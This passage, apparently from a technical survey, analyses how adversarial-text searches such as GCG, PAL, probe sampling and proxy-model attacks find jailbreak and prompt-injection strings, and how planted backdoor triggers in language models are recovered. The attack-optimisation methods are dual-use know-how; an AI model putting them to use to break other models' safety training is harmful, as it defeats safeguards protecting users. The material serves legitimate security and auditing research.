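Log-probabilities may still be able to guide a search, even though one scoring method failed. A third attack in the same work added random tokens to an injection and kept those that raised the log-probability of the target string. It also kept several of the best texts, which makes a search less dependent on any single choice. Its success rates ranged from 10% to 98.6% across twelve combinations of task and private data. There was no comparison version with random numbers in place of the log-probabilities, so these rates don't show how much the log-probabilities contributed.

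### More candidates in each round

A searcher can also try to improve each choice by scoring more candidates. Labunets and colleagues tested this in their Gemma 2 simulations, using a variant of their search that picked the position to change at random. Larger batches helped considerably up to about 125 candidates. Beyond 1,000, they did not significantly improve success, although the loss fell again at 2,000.

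The normal model predicts this slow growth. The expected gain from one choice rises by about 26% between 125 and 1,000 candidates, but by only 6% between 1,000 and 2,000. The further drop in loss at 2,000 candidates also suggests that lowering the loss was no longer turning many failures into successes.

The simulation used the exact loss, so it does not show where the benefit would level off for a surrogate. Rare candidates with unusually low offsets, as in the earlier example, could make the benefit level off sooner or even reverse.

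## Searches whose exact answer is known

A searcher can almost never check whether a text has the lowest possible loss. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰² possible texts. Scoring all of them at a billion per second would take about 10⁹³ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe, which is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds.

A text with a loss close to zero is nearly the best possible, but it may not be the best one, or the one that somebody else used. Researchers study this using searches whose answer they already know.

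### What a planted answer can test

One way to create a known answer is to train a model to respond in a fixed way to a chosen phrase. Security researchers call the phrase a trigger and the trained response a backdoor or trojan. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a harmless case in Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers trained it to switch from English to French when given a nine-token Latin phrase.

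The planted trigger may not have the lowest loss of all texts. Training lowers the trigger's loss but doesn't ensure that every other text has a higher one, so the trigger's loss is only an upper bound on the minimum. If a search misses the trigger, comparing the loss of the text it found with the trigger's loss can help explain why.

| Loss of the text found, compared with the planted one | Likely reason for missing the planted text |
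|---|---|
| Clearly higher | The search stopped too early, often at a local optimum, where no single change lowers the loss |
| About the same | Many texts do equally well |
| Clearly lower | The score does not single out the planted text |

The comparison is only valid for the score that the search minimised. More than one reason can apply to the same model, too.

### Producing the target without finding the trigger

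The organisers of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge trained open models from the Pythia family to contain 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 target strings. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the design and results. Competitors had the model's weights, all the target strings and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to predict the triggers for the other 80.

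The organisers scored recall and elicitation separately. Recall measured how closely the predictions matched the planted triggers. The organisers compared each planted trigger with its most similar prediction using BLEU, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged the scores. The elicitation score measured whether the predicted triggers worked, using BLEU to compare the model's output with the target string.

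| Method | Recall | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GCG, public code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.167 | 0.987 |
| Random sentences resembling the known triggers | 0.14 to 0.17 | not reported |

The winning team could make the model produce nearly every target string, but its recall was no better than that of random sentences. Recall also counts accidental overlaps, so the team's 0.167 doesn't mean that it found a sixth of the triggers. If it had found exactly one of the ten triggers for every target and matched the other nine by accident at 0.14 each, its recall would have been about 0.23.

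The texts worked, so a failure to lower the loss can't be the main explanation. The strongest evidence comes from searches that started at a planted trigger. On the development-phase models, these searches easily found texts that scored better than the trigger, whichever objective Maloyan and colleagues tried. The organisers then tried to plant the triggers more firmly. In the final models, the triggers were more often local optima, but still not consistently. A perfect search on these models would often have moved away from the planted trigger.

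Working texts were also plentiful. Competitors chose 20 predictions for each target, and Maloyan and colleagues describe post-processing that discarded any prediction too similar to one already chosen. One team found that a known trigger for one target was a good starting point when searching for a trigger for another, even if the two had nothing visible in common. This sped up the search, but top recall scores stayed level with those of random sentences.

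*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) revisits the challenge and expresses doubt that such methods are suitable for reliable audits. Its scores for three of the methods match those of Maloyan and colleagues to the third decimal, so it probably reports the same experiments. It also suggests that the gap between elicitation and recall widens in larger models, but does not test this. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) describes a competition on code-writing models that uses the same two scores.

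### Five models with one trigger each

A second competition produced clear examples of both a search that fell short and a wrong text that scored better than the right one. In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe planting a different trigger in each of five copies of the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Each trigger switched off the model's safety training when a user added it to a question. A separate reward model rated the safety of the answers, and teams looked for a text of 5 to 15 tokens that made the average rating as low as possible. There were about 4 × 10⁶⁷ possible texts of 15 tokens alone. Twelve teams made valid submissions.

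| Model | Rating with no trigger | With the planted trigger | With the best submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.74 | −12.02 | −6.98 |
| 2 | 2.50 | −7.14 | −6.97 |
| 3 | 1.86 | −5.88 | −5.65 |
| 4 | 3.18 | −5.18 | −7.09 |
| 5 | 1.77 | −7.52 | −7.33 |

On model 1, the planted trigger scored far better than anything the teams submitted, but none of their searches found it. On model 4, one team found the planted trigger exactly, but another team's text scored better and shared no tokens with it. Rando and colleagues write that only one submission beat a planted trigger, but their leaderboard shows a second, also on model 4, with a rating of −6.02, which puts the planted trigger third on that model.

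The near-misses on models 2, 3 and 5 had different causes, although they look alike in the table. On model 5, the best submission was the planted trigger without its last character. On model 2, the best submission shared some of the trigger's characters but had unrelated fragments in place of the rest.

Finding the exact trigger depended on information that the ratings didn't contain. All five models came from the same base model, and the two leading teams guessed that training had shifted the embeddings of the trigger tokens most. For models 2 to 5, the winning team used this to cut the vocabulary from 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62, which left at most about 9 × 10⁸ possible five-token texts. For model 1, it could only cut the vocabulary to 480 tokens, or about 2.5 × 10¹³ texts, which may help explain why the search fell so far short there.

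The organisers had also announced that some triggers were readable English, and the team that found the exact trigger used this hint to fill gaps on model 5. Rando and colleagues point out that an auditor is unlikely to have several sister models to compare.

### When the true prompt has the best possible score

A planted trigger may not be the minimum of the score, but researchers can choose a score for which the known answer is. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, took 100 ordinary instructions, such as a request for two ways to aerate soil. They had a model called Vicuna write 100 answers to each one, then used GCG to look for a prompt that made those answers as probable as possible. They measured the distance between the true prompt $p^*$ and another prompt $p$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

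$$d(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log P(d \mid p^*) - \log P(d \mid p)\right],$$

where the average runs over answers $d$ that the model writes to the true prompt. This distance is never negative, and it is zero for the true prompt. Apart from sampling error in the 100 answers, no other text can score better.

The searches nevertheless ended at different texts, many of them garbled. In the five examples in Melamed and colleagues' introduction, these "evil twins" had distances of 1.6 to 4.4, while readable guesses by GPT-4 had distances of 12.9 to 19.4. For the question about soil, the twin's distance was 3.7. If the distances use natural logarithms, a typical answer was about 40 times less probable after the twin than after the true prompt, and about 270 million times less probable after GPT-4's reworded question.

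The twins were good substitutes for the true prompts, but not as good as the originals. Across the 100 instructions, the true prompt took at least 99% of the wins against every method, so the searches had stopped short of a better text. Searches that began from GPT-4's guess also beat searches that began from arbitrary tokens on 90% of the instructions. This dependence on the starting point is typical of a search that gets stuck in local optima.

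Computing the first term of the distance requires the true prompt, so the search minimises only the second. The score therefore differs from the distance by an unknown constant, so the searcher couldn't have used it to tell how close the distance was to zero.

*Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024) uses GCG to find 20-token prompts for 800 target sentences. It compares the average loss per token under these prompts with the loss under a known text, a plain request to repeat the sentence, which does not necessarily have the lowest possible loss. For Wikipedia sentences on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the loss was 0.60 with the optimised gibberish and 1.9 with the plain request. On Vicuna, the plain request had the lower loss in seven of eight combinations of model and text source, with 0.09 against 0.26 for Wikipedia sentences. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the difference comes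 from Vicuna's extensive training to be helpful.

On Vicuna, the plain request shows that a better text existed, but the search might not have been able to reach it, because the request contains the whole target sentence and could be longer than 20 tokens. On Llama 2, the result shows that a sensible, readable prompt can be far from the minimum.

The gibberish was also fragile. Removing or replacing one token broke more than 70% of the successful prompts. If a planted trigger is equally fragile, a text with all but one of the trigger's tokens may score no better than a random text, so the scores would not guide a greedy search toward the trigger.

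### Recovering a text one token at a time

Exact recovery is possible with a different kind of score. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs an input from a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes at each position of a text.

Nikolaou and colleagues first prove that two different texts almost never give the same hidden state at the last token. For any two texts, the squared distance between these states is a very smooth function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has zero probability of landing in. They construct one set of weights that separates the two texts, so the function isn't zero everywhere. They then show that ordinary training doesn't move the weights into the zero-probability set. Billions of comparisons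 on six models turned up no two texts with the same state. Two texts can still share a state if someone gives two tokens identical embeddings or rounds the weights.

The reconstruction works from left to right. The hidden state at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens until one reproduces the observed state. It then fixes that token and moves to the next position, repeating the process until it has recovered every token. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, this takes at most 2.56 million trials instead of 10¹⁰².

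The search works because only the true token reproduces the state exactly, which gives the score a unique minimum, and because the problem's structure lets the search identify each token before moving to the next.

A unique minimum isn't enough for a search to find the answer efficiently if it can't confirm tokens one at a time. The last hidden state alone identifies the text in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work an efficient way to recover the text from it. Similarly, in the search for evil twins, the true prompt had the best score, but the search couldn't confirm the prompt's first token while the others were still wrong.

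The target logprob generally meets neither condition. It is one number for the whole text, and each token's effect on it depends on all the other tokens. Its minimum may also not be at the planted trigger, as the competitions showed.

A searcher also could not identify an unknown text by matching its reported loss. Picking out one of 10¹⁰² texts takes about 339 bits, and a standard computer number holds 64, so on average more than 10⁸² texts would share each possible value. Hidden states contain far more numbers, but even a close match to them may not identify the text. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) warns that an arbitrary input fitted to approximate a model's output need not resemble the original at all.

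### Shortening the list of candidates

A search does not need the token-by-token structure if it has a short list of candidates, because it can score every one. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that works this way (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026). Models with backdoors tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoors, so the scanner first gets the model to reproduce some of its training text, then looks for fragments that recur and scores only those.

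The scanner isn't given the target string, so it can't use the target logprob. Its score combines three signs of a trigger: attention from the rest of the prompt to the fragment is low, the output becomes more predictable, and the output departs from what the model would normally write. The scanner keeps the ten best-scoring fragments and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The five misses had two main causes. Sometimes the scanner failed to isolate the trigger in the leaked text, so the trigger never became a candidate. In other cases, the trigger was a candidate, but the score failed to rank it in the top ten.

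The scanner sometimes detected a model without finding its exact trigger. For 12 models based on Phi-4-mini, the reconstructed triggers matched the planted ones perfectly. For 12 based on Llama 3.1, the average similarity was only 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the scanner still detected ten. In a harder test with six models that wrote insecure code, it detected five. One trigger it found there looked nothing like the planted one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

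Parts of a trigger often worked too. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. This should help a search, because the score can improve before the whole trigger is found, but it also means that more texts work. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train the model to ignore near-misses. That would leave fewer equivalent texts but also remove the partial successes that could guide a search.

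Microsoft's scanner depends on the trigger being a fixed phrase that the model repeats. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this premise on a backdoor that responds to an obsessive tone about fictional franchises. Only one of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it. The test used plain sampling instead of Microsoft's full procedure, so it challenges the premise more than the scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues used models' internal workings to look for triggers defined by meaning, starting from the behaviour that the triggers cause. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

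### When an equivalent text is enough

An auditor who wants to know whether any text can make a model produce a given output needs to find only one that works. Most robustness tests check whether such a text exists, and the near-perfect elicitation scores in the Trojan Detection Challenge are evidence that one does for the models and outputs tested there.

Finding a text that makes a model produce a suspicious sentence does not prove that somebody planted a backdoor, because the search may have found a weakness that clean models share. Cherepanova and Zou made ordinary models produce chosen sentences, with success rates between 13% and 81% depending on the model and the source of the sentence. The auditor therefore needs to run the same search on clean models, as Bullwinkel and colleagues did with their scanner.

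An auditor tracing a backdoor to its source needs the exact text. The auditor can find the poisoned examples by searching the training set for the planted phrase, but an unrelated text with the same effect won't appear there. The exact text also matters when recovering a user's prompt, because a garbled string may reproduce the answers without revealing what the user wrote.

An auditor may need more than the exact trigger to block a backdoor, because a filter for one text, whether the planted trigger or an equivalent, would let the others through. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also drew out harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. Training the model to resist the texts a search finds is also risky. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite an earlier finding that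 adversarial training made backdoors harder to detect without removing them.

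## Using a cheap score to shortlist and the exact loss to decide

A search may be able to compute the exact loss but lack the compute to do so for every candidate. It can instead use a surrogate that takes less compute to shortlist candidates from a large pool, then use the attacked model to compute the exact loss of only the shortlisted texts. The search keeps the one with the lowest exact loss.

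The search that Labunets and colleagues ran against Gemini did not check candidates against the exact loss at each step, so it could move to a worse text when a score was misleading. If the exact loss is used to choose from the shortlist, a misleading score only wastes a place on it.

### What a shortlist has to contain

A shortlist works if it contains at least one good candidate, wherever the surrogate ranked it. In the earlier normal model, with 1,000 candidates and a correlation of 0.5, the candidate with the lowest surrogate score is rarely the best. But the 50 lowest-scoring candidates include the best about 49% of the time, and when they don't, they usually include one nearly as good.

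Suppose the shortlist holds $k$ candidates, and let $m$ be the average number of standard deviations by which their surrogate scores beat the mean. If $k$ is a small part of the pool, the expected gain over a random candidate is roughly

$$G \approx \sigma_L \left( \rho\, m + \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}\; e_k \right),$$

where $e_k$ is again the expected maximum of $k$ standard normal draws. The first term comes from the surrogate. The second comes from the exact check, which is valuable because the shortlisted candidates still differ a lot. A surrogate with a correlation of 0.5 explains only a quarter of the variation in the exact loss.

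The table gives the expected gain for a pool of 1,000, in standard deviations of the exact loss.

| Exact losses computed | Surrogate with correlation 0.5 | Surrogate with correlation 0.2 | Random shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

When the surrogate's correlation with the exact loss is only 0.2, checking the exact loss of its top 50 candidates gets about 80% of the gain from checking all 1,000. A random shortlist of 50 gets about 70%, so good results from a shortlist are weak evidence that the surrogate predicts the exact loss well.

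The exact check also removes most of the harm from rare, large errors. In the earlier example, 1% of candidates had surrogate scores that were far too low, so about ten misleading candidates would sit at the top of a list of 1,000. A shortlist of 20 would almost always include the best of the other candidates as well, and the exact loss would then show which one it is.

The exact-loss check can't recover a candidate that the surrogate left out. If the most effective edits share a feature that the surrogate penalises, the correlation may be negative. At a correlation of −0.2, a shortlist of 50 would gain about 1.8, less than a random shortlist of the same size.

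### Estimating a swap from the gradient

The gradient is the most common surrogate of this kind. Fix every token of the input except one, and treat the loss as a function of that token's embedding. Replacing the token moves the embedding by $\delta = e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}$. Taylor's theorem gives

$$L(e_{\text{old}} + \delta) = L(e_{\text{old}}) + g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta,$$

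where $g$ is the gradient at the old embedding and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at some point on the line between the two embeddings. Dropping the last term leaves the linear estimate from the introduction to gradients above.

Dropping that term causes little error if the step is short enough, because halving the step halves the linear term but cuts the dropped term to about a quarter. But a search over texts has to take the whole step to a new token. Suppose the loss initially falls at a rate of 0.2 along the line to that token, and its second derivative along the line is 1 throughout. The estimated change is a fall of 0.2, but the loss actually rises by 0.3. A tenth of the way along, it would have fallen by 0.015.

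The estimate takes little compute because a single matrix multiplication combines the gradients at all positions with the embeddings of the whole vocabulary. The current token contributes the same amount, $-g \cdot e_{\text{old}}$, to every estimate at its position, so a search needs this term only when it compares replacements at different positions.

Li, Liu and Gao (2023) give a few examples of the error in *Make Text Unlearnable*. They wanted to protect people's posts from being used as training data, so they swapped one word in each text to lower a classifier's loss, which would leave the classifier little to learn from the text. The classifier was a small network that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative.

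| State of the classifier | Loss before | Loss after | Actual change | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.6931 | 0.6833 | −0.0098 | −0.0004 |
| Trained, first example | 0.4457 | 0.0782 | −0.3675 | −0.0012 |
| Trained, second example | 0.4905 | 0.0714 | −0.4191 | −0.0379 |

The estimates have the right sign but are between about 11 and 300 times too small. The trained classifier had learned to rely on a symbol that marked each class, and a linear estimate tends to be inaccurate when a model reacts sharply to one token. The printed formula also omits the current word's term, which may explain part of the gap. Three examples from a small network are weak evidence about language models, but they show why a search should not use the estimate to predict the loss. Estimates that are far too small can still be used for a shortlist if they rank the candidates in roughly the right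 order.

### From HotFlip to GCG

HotFlip, a 2018 attack on text classifiers, introduced this estimate. The version that Ben-Tov and Sharif tested makes the swap with the best estimate and never checks the loss. AutoPrompt, from 2020, uses the gradient to shortlist candidates and then computes their losses. GCG slightly modifies AutoPrompt.

A round of GCG goes as follows:

1. The search computes the gradient at every position it may change.
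2. For each position, it shortlists the tokens with the best estimates, typically 256 of them.
3. It draws a batch of swaps at random from these shortlists, typically 512.
4. It computes the exact loss of each resulting text and keeps the text with the lowest.

With 20 positions, the shortlists hold 5,120 of the more than two million possible swaps. The search ignores gradient rank within a shortlist, so the token ranked 1st and the token ranked 256th are equally likely to enter the batch. It then uses the exact loss to choose a swap from the batch.

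Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison of 14 methods shows the benefit of checking the exact loss. HotFlip came last, significantly behind every other method, including AutoPrompt. HotFlip and AutoPrompt both use the gradient, and they had the same computing budget. AutoPrompt checked the exact loss of 512 candidates at each step. HotFlip skips this check, so it could have taken more than a hundred steps for each of AutoPrompt's, but it still did worse.

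### How well the estimate ranks swaps

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) tested the ranking directly, but in a search with a different goal, which was to find texts that strongly activate a chosen direction inside the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Interpretability researchers use such texts to work out what the direction represents.

They took the intermediate texts from saved GCG searches for 50 directions and generated new token swaps for them. Half of the swaps came from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradient estimates. The other half used tokens sampled from those to which the model assigned high probability at that position. They then recorded which swaps raised the activation and where the gradient had ranked them.

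Within the top 1,024, swaps to tokens near the bottom of the list produced improvements almost as often as swaps to tokens near the top, but the best-ranked tokens accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, improvements were more common among those with better estimates.

The gradient therefore seems to work as a coarse filter. It raises the share of good swaps in the pool and occasionally ranks a very good one near the top, but it doesn't reliably show which of two shortlisted swaps is better. This is enough for GCG, which samples at random from the shortlist and uses the exact loss to choose among the samples.

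The filter also misses some useful tokens. Among the tokens the model considered likely, many that lowered the loss had middling gradient ranks, and some were at the very bottom. The lowest-ranked of these were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens. A search that draws only from the gradient's shortlist will never try them, however many candidates it checks.

These results are for an internal activation in one small model, and Cardoso and colleagues do not report a correlation between estimated and actual changes. An activation may also be harder to predict than a target logprob. Some directions respond to only one token in the vocabulary, and the gradient at a text without that token may barely point towards that token.

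### Predicting the gradient instead of computing it

If a shortlist tolerates a poor gradient, a search might get away with guessing it. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, tried this to save the backward pass. Their method runs the model forwards, takes the hidden state $h$ from an intermediate layer, and predicts the gradient as

$$\hat{g} = A h + b.$$

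They fitted $A$ and $b$ by linear regression on hidden states and true gradients recorded from a set of training prompts. Setting $A = \text{Cov}(g, h)\, \text{Cov}(h, h)^{-1}$ gives the smallest mean squared error of any prediction of this form. In an idealised, infinitely wide network, under further assumptions, no other function of $h$ does better on average. Even then, the prediction is an average over possible gradients, so it can differ from the true gradient.

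The predictions were rough for real models. In a test on Qwen2.5-3B, the cosine similarity between predicted and true gradients ranged from 0.33 to 0.43, depending on the training and test prompts. Identical directions would score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. The predicted and true gradients had the same sign in about 60% of components, compared with 50% for guessing.

Ciosek and colleagues used the predictions in two kinds of attack, only the second of which checked the exact loss. The first made small changes directly to the embeddings, following the gradient without comparing losses. Only someone who runs the model can do this, because the altered embeddings don't correspond to any text. The second was GCG with predicted gradients in place of true ones, and it still used the exact loss to choose among the candidates. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench, a public set of harmful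 requests.

| Model | Gradient | One unchecked step | Ten unchecked steps | GCG, exact loss decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | true | 12.6% | 35.6% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | predicted | 6.8% | 3.9% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | true | 24.5% | 72.1% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | predicted | 11.6% | 18.7% | 50.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | true | 18.6% | 49.3% | 17.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | predicted | 15.4% | 15.4% | 19.4% |

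Ten unchecked steps succeeded about three times as often as one with true gradients, but with predicted gradients the extra steps helped only on Qwen2.5-3B. On Qwen3-4B, the success rate with predicted gradients fell from 6.8% to 3.9%. That drop is within the margin of error, but the extra steps clearly didn't bring the improvement seen with true gradients, which reached 35.6%. Ciosek and colleagues suggest that errors compound over the steps. Nearby embeddings give similar hidden states, so the regression probably makes similar mistakes at each step, and these add up, whereas random mistakes would partly cancel.

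When the exact loss was used to choose among shortlisted candidates, the difference between true and predicted gradients was within the margin of error on all three models. For Llama 2, the contrast between attacks with and without this check was even sharper on JailbreakBench, a second set of requests. Ten steps without the check succeeded 26% of the time with true gradients and never with predicted ones, while GCG, which includes the check, succeeded 21% of the time with either. The two kinds of attack also differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the results are consistent with the shortlist model.

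The GCG result is hard to interpret because the experiment lacks a comparison with random proposals. Ciosek and colleagues compared their search with adding a random string to each request. The random string did much worse on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 2, so searching helps. Testing whether the predicted gradient helps would require a search with random proposals and the same exact-loss check, as they acknowledge. If that search did as well, the match between true and predicted gradients would mean only that the proposals hardly mattered.

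How much time this saves depends on the attack. On Qwen3-4B, the one-step attack with predicted gradients ran about twelve times as fast, so it produced six times as many successes per second despite its lower success rate. GCG got 1.5 to 3 times faster. That is more than one would expect, because a round of GCG with 512 candidates still needs 512 forward passes for the exact check, and removing one backward pass should hardly shorten it. Some of the gain may come from other differences between the two programs. The regression also has to be fitted again for each model and type of prompt. In one test of the one-step attack, fitting took three to four minutes, and the faster attack made up for that time only after 1,280 to 2,113 examples.

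### Letting a smaller model draw up the shortlist

In GCG, the 512 exact losses take most of the time. Zhao and colleagues cut that cost by letting a much smaller "draft" model score the batch first. Their method, probe sampling, adds the following steps to each round:

1. The draft model computes its own loss for all 512 candidates.
2. Meanwhile, the attacked model computes the exact loss for a random 32 of them, the probe set.
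3. The search compares how the two models rank those 32 and turns the result into an agreement score $\alpha$.
4. It shortlists the $(1 - \alpha) \times 64$ candidates with the lowest draft losses, so that closer agreement gives a shorter list.
5. The attacked model scores the shortlist, and the search keeps the best text from the shortlist and the probe set together.

GPT-2's average score of 0.45 makes a shortlist of about 35, so the attacked model scores at most 67 candidates instead of 512.

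The printed formula for the score works out to $\alpha = (1 + r)/2$, where $r$ is Spearman's rank correlation. Two unrelated models would score 0.5, and only two with exactly opposite rankings would score 0. The published code uses $r$ itself, so unrelated models score 0.

Under either reading, the rule relies heavily on the draft model even when that model's ranking is worthless. For two unrelated models, it would shortlist 32 of the 512 candidates by the printed formula and 64 by the code. The size of the shortlist also changes little from round to round. It is 28 when the score is one standard deviation above average and 42 when the score is one standard deviation below.

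Even if the draft model's ranking were worthless, the search would in effect choose from 67 random candidates, and in the normal model the best of 67 still keeps 78% of the gain from the best of 512. Each round also does at least as well as the best of the 32 candidates in the probe set, because the attacked model scores all of them regardless of how the draft model ranks them.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 100 harmful requests with Llama 2 7B Chat. The success rate rose from 69% to 81%, and the average time per round fell from 9.2 seconds to 2.6. On Vicuna, where plain GCG already succeeded 99% of the time, the success rate was 100% and the speed doubled. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". This test counts evasive or incoherent answers as successes, so the rates probably overstate how often the models complied.

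### Why the success rate went up

Surprisingly, the search with less information succeeds more often. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the draft model adds useful randomness, which may keep a greedy search from getting stuck. This explanation is plausible, but one of their own checks casts doubt on it.

In that check, they varied the size of the probe set on a separate set of 100 requests, where plain GCG had succeeded 66% of the time. The success rate was 85% with the standard probe set of 32 candidates and 87% with all 512. But with all 512, the attacked model scores every candidate and the search keeps the best, which is what plain GCG does. That version should therefore have succeeded about as often as plain GCG, and the 21-point gap is too large to attribute to the choice of 100 requests. Something else must have differed between the two programs or the two runs, and it could also account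 for the rise from 69% to 81%.

The same check supports the more modest claim that using a shortlist makes the search only slightly less successful. Computing about 67 exact losses per round instead of 512 lowered the success rate from 87% to 85% and made each round 3.7 times as fast. Results on harmless tasks were similar. Zhao and colleagues used probe sampling with AutoPrompt to find prompts for judging the sentiment of film reviews, and their draft model was a smaller version of the model being prompted. Accuracy fell from 91.4% to 90.6%, and the search ran 1.8 times as fast. In a search for prompts that help a model solve school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 21.3% to 22.4% and the search ran 2.3 times as fast. These tasks have correct answers, so the results don't depend on a list of refusal phrases.

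None of these tests included a search that simply scored 67 random candidates per round. The normal model suggests that such a search would do fairly well. Without that comparison, the tests can't show how much the draft model contributed.

### A better score and a worse result

Comparing draft models might have answered that question, since a draft model that agrees more closely with the attacked model should produce better shortlists. Zhao and colleagues tried seven draft models against Llama 2, on the same requests as the check above. The shortlist sizes in the table follow from the average scores.

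| Draft model | Agreement score | Approximate shortlist | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheared LLaMA | 0.35 | 42 | 91% |
| GPT-2 | 0.45 | 35 | 85% |
| BART | 0.46 | 35 | 76% |
| GPT-Neo | 0.51 | 31 | 81% |
| Phi | 0.52 | 31 | 82% |
| TinyLlama | 0.52 | 31 | 72% |
| Flan-T5 | 0.61 | 25 | 57% |

Models with higher agreement scores tended to have lower success rates, the opposite of what one would expect. The model with the lowest score had the highest success rate, the model with the highest score had the lowest, and the rank correlation across all seven is about −0.8. Zhao and colleagues attribute Sheared LLaMA's success to its origin as a cut-down version of Llama 2, and the weaker results of other models to their being very different from Llama 2. The agreement scores contradict this, unless agreement over a random probe set is the wrong thing to measure. They also write that the weaker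 draft models still beat plain GCG, but Flan-T5 did not, with a success rate of 57% against GCG's 66%.

This may be partly because a rank correlation gives the worst candidates as much weight as the best. Flan-T5's correlation could have come from agreement about which swaps were harmful, which does little to help choose a shortlist.

The rule may also have contributed, because it shortens the list when agreement is closer. Flan-T5's lists had room for only about 25 candidates, while Sheared LLaMA's had room for 42, so Flan-T5 had fewer chances to include a good one. When Zhao and colleagues cut the lists much further, to about 4 candidates with GPT-2, the success rate fell to 60%. But lengthening them to about 70 gave 81%, slightly below the 85% for the standard length, so list length can't explain everything. With 100 requests, differences of 5 or 10 points between draft models may also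 be due to chance.

On this evidence, $\alpha$ does not indicate when the draft model is unreliable, which a score that sets the length of the shortlist should do. Fixing $\alpha$ at 0, which gives a shortlist of 64 in every round, yielded a success rate of 81%, compared with 85% for the adaptive rule, a difference well within the noise.

### Proxies for a model behind an interface

In probe sampling, the searcher can run the attacked model and uses the draft model only to save time. For a remote model, a second model may be the only source of a gradient. In 2024, Sitawarin and colleagues and Hayase and colleagues both described searches that use an open model, the proxy, to help find texts to try on a closed one.

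A proxy model's gradient can mislead the search both because the proxy differs from the remote model and because the gradient gives only a linear estimate of the change in loss. If the remote service returns the loss of the target string, the search can catch both errors by comparing the shortlisted candidates on that loss, as GCG does. If the search has to use some other score for the final choice, it loses the check that makes a poor proxy tolerable, and any offset in that score can again distort the result.

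### Gradients against random proposals at equal cost

Running time is a poor basis for comparing searches because it depends on the implementation. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran two implementations of GCG with identical settings, and one took about 60 minutes while the other took about 149. This 2.5-fold difference came from engineering alone, and it is similar to several of the speed-ups above. When they compared 14 methods, they therefore fixed the number of arithmetic operations at roughly that of one original GCG run. They ran each method 45 times on each of four models.

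PAL came first. MAC, a version of GCG that blends each gradient with those of previous rounds, came second with an average rank of about 3.5, but its lead over GCG was too small to be significant. The blending should help if much of the error in the estimate changes from one text to the next.

RAL replaces PAL's gradient with random numbers but keeps the exact loss check, and it was not significantly worse than GCG. This result supplies some of the evidence that the studies of predicted gradients and probe sampling lack. Most of the success of these searches evidently comes from checking candidates with the exact loss, and the gradient adds a moderate amount.

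That amount is uncertain because the methods also check different numbers of candidates per round. GCG checked 512, PAL 128 and RAL 32. RAL could run about 16 rounds with the computation GCG uses for one. In the normal model, the best of 32 candidates is 2.07 standard deviations better than average and the best of 512 is 3.04 better, so one large batch gains much less than several small ones as long as improvements are easy to find. This may partly explain why RAL did well and why PAL did better than GCG. A test would have to give PAL and RAL the same batch size to isolate the effect of the gradient.

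PAL came first at every budget Ben-Tov and Sharif tried. The ranking of the methods at a third of the full budget was almost the same as at the full budget, but the ranking at a thirtieth agreed with the full-budget ranking only moderately. Methods that build a text from left to right did better at a thirtieth because they reach a low loss quickly and then stop improving. In a second comparison, where the searches had to make a passage rank highly in a search engine, PAL, MAC and GCG took the first three places.

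Neither comparison tested a separate model as a proxy. Ben-Tov and Sharif used the attacked model itself as PAL's proxy, so the only error in using its gradients came from the linear estimate. With a different model as the proxy, PAL's lead over random proposals could shrink or disappear.

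## How well the target logprob predicts a successful attack

Earlier sections compared each surrogate with the exact loss, which is itself a surrogate. An attacker wants any response that a judge will accept, but the search scores only how likely one fixed string is, usually the opening of a compliant answer. An adversarial text can make that opening almost certain and still produce a useless response, or it can produce an acceptable response that opens differently.

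### What the judge accepts and what the search scores

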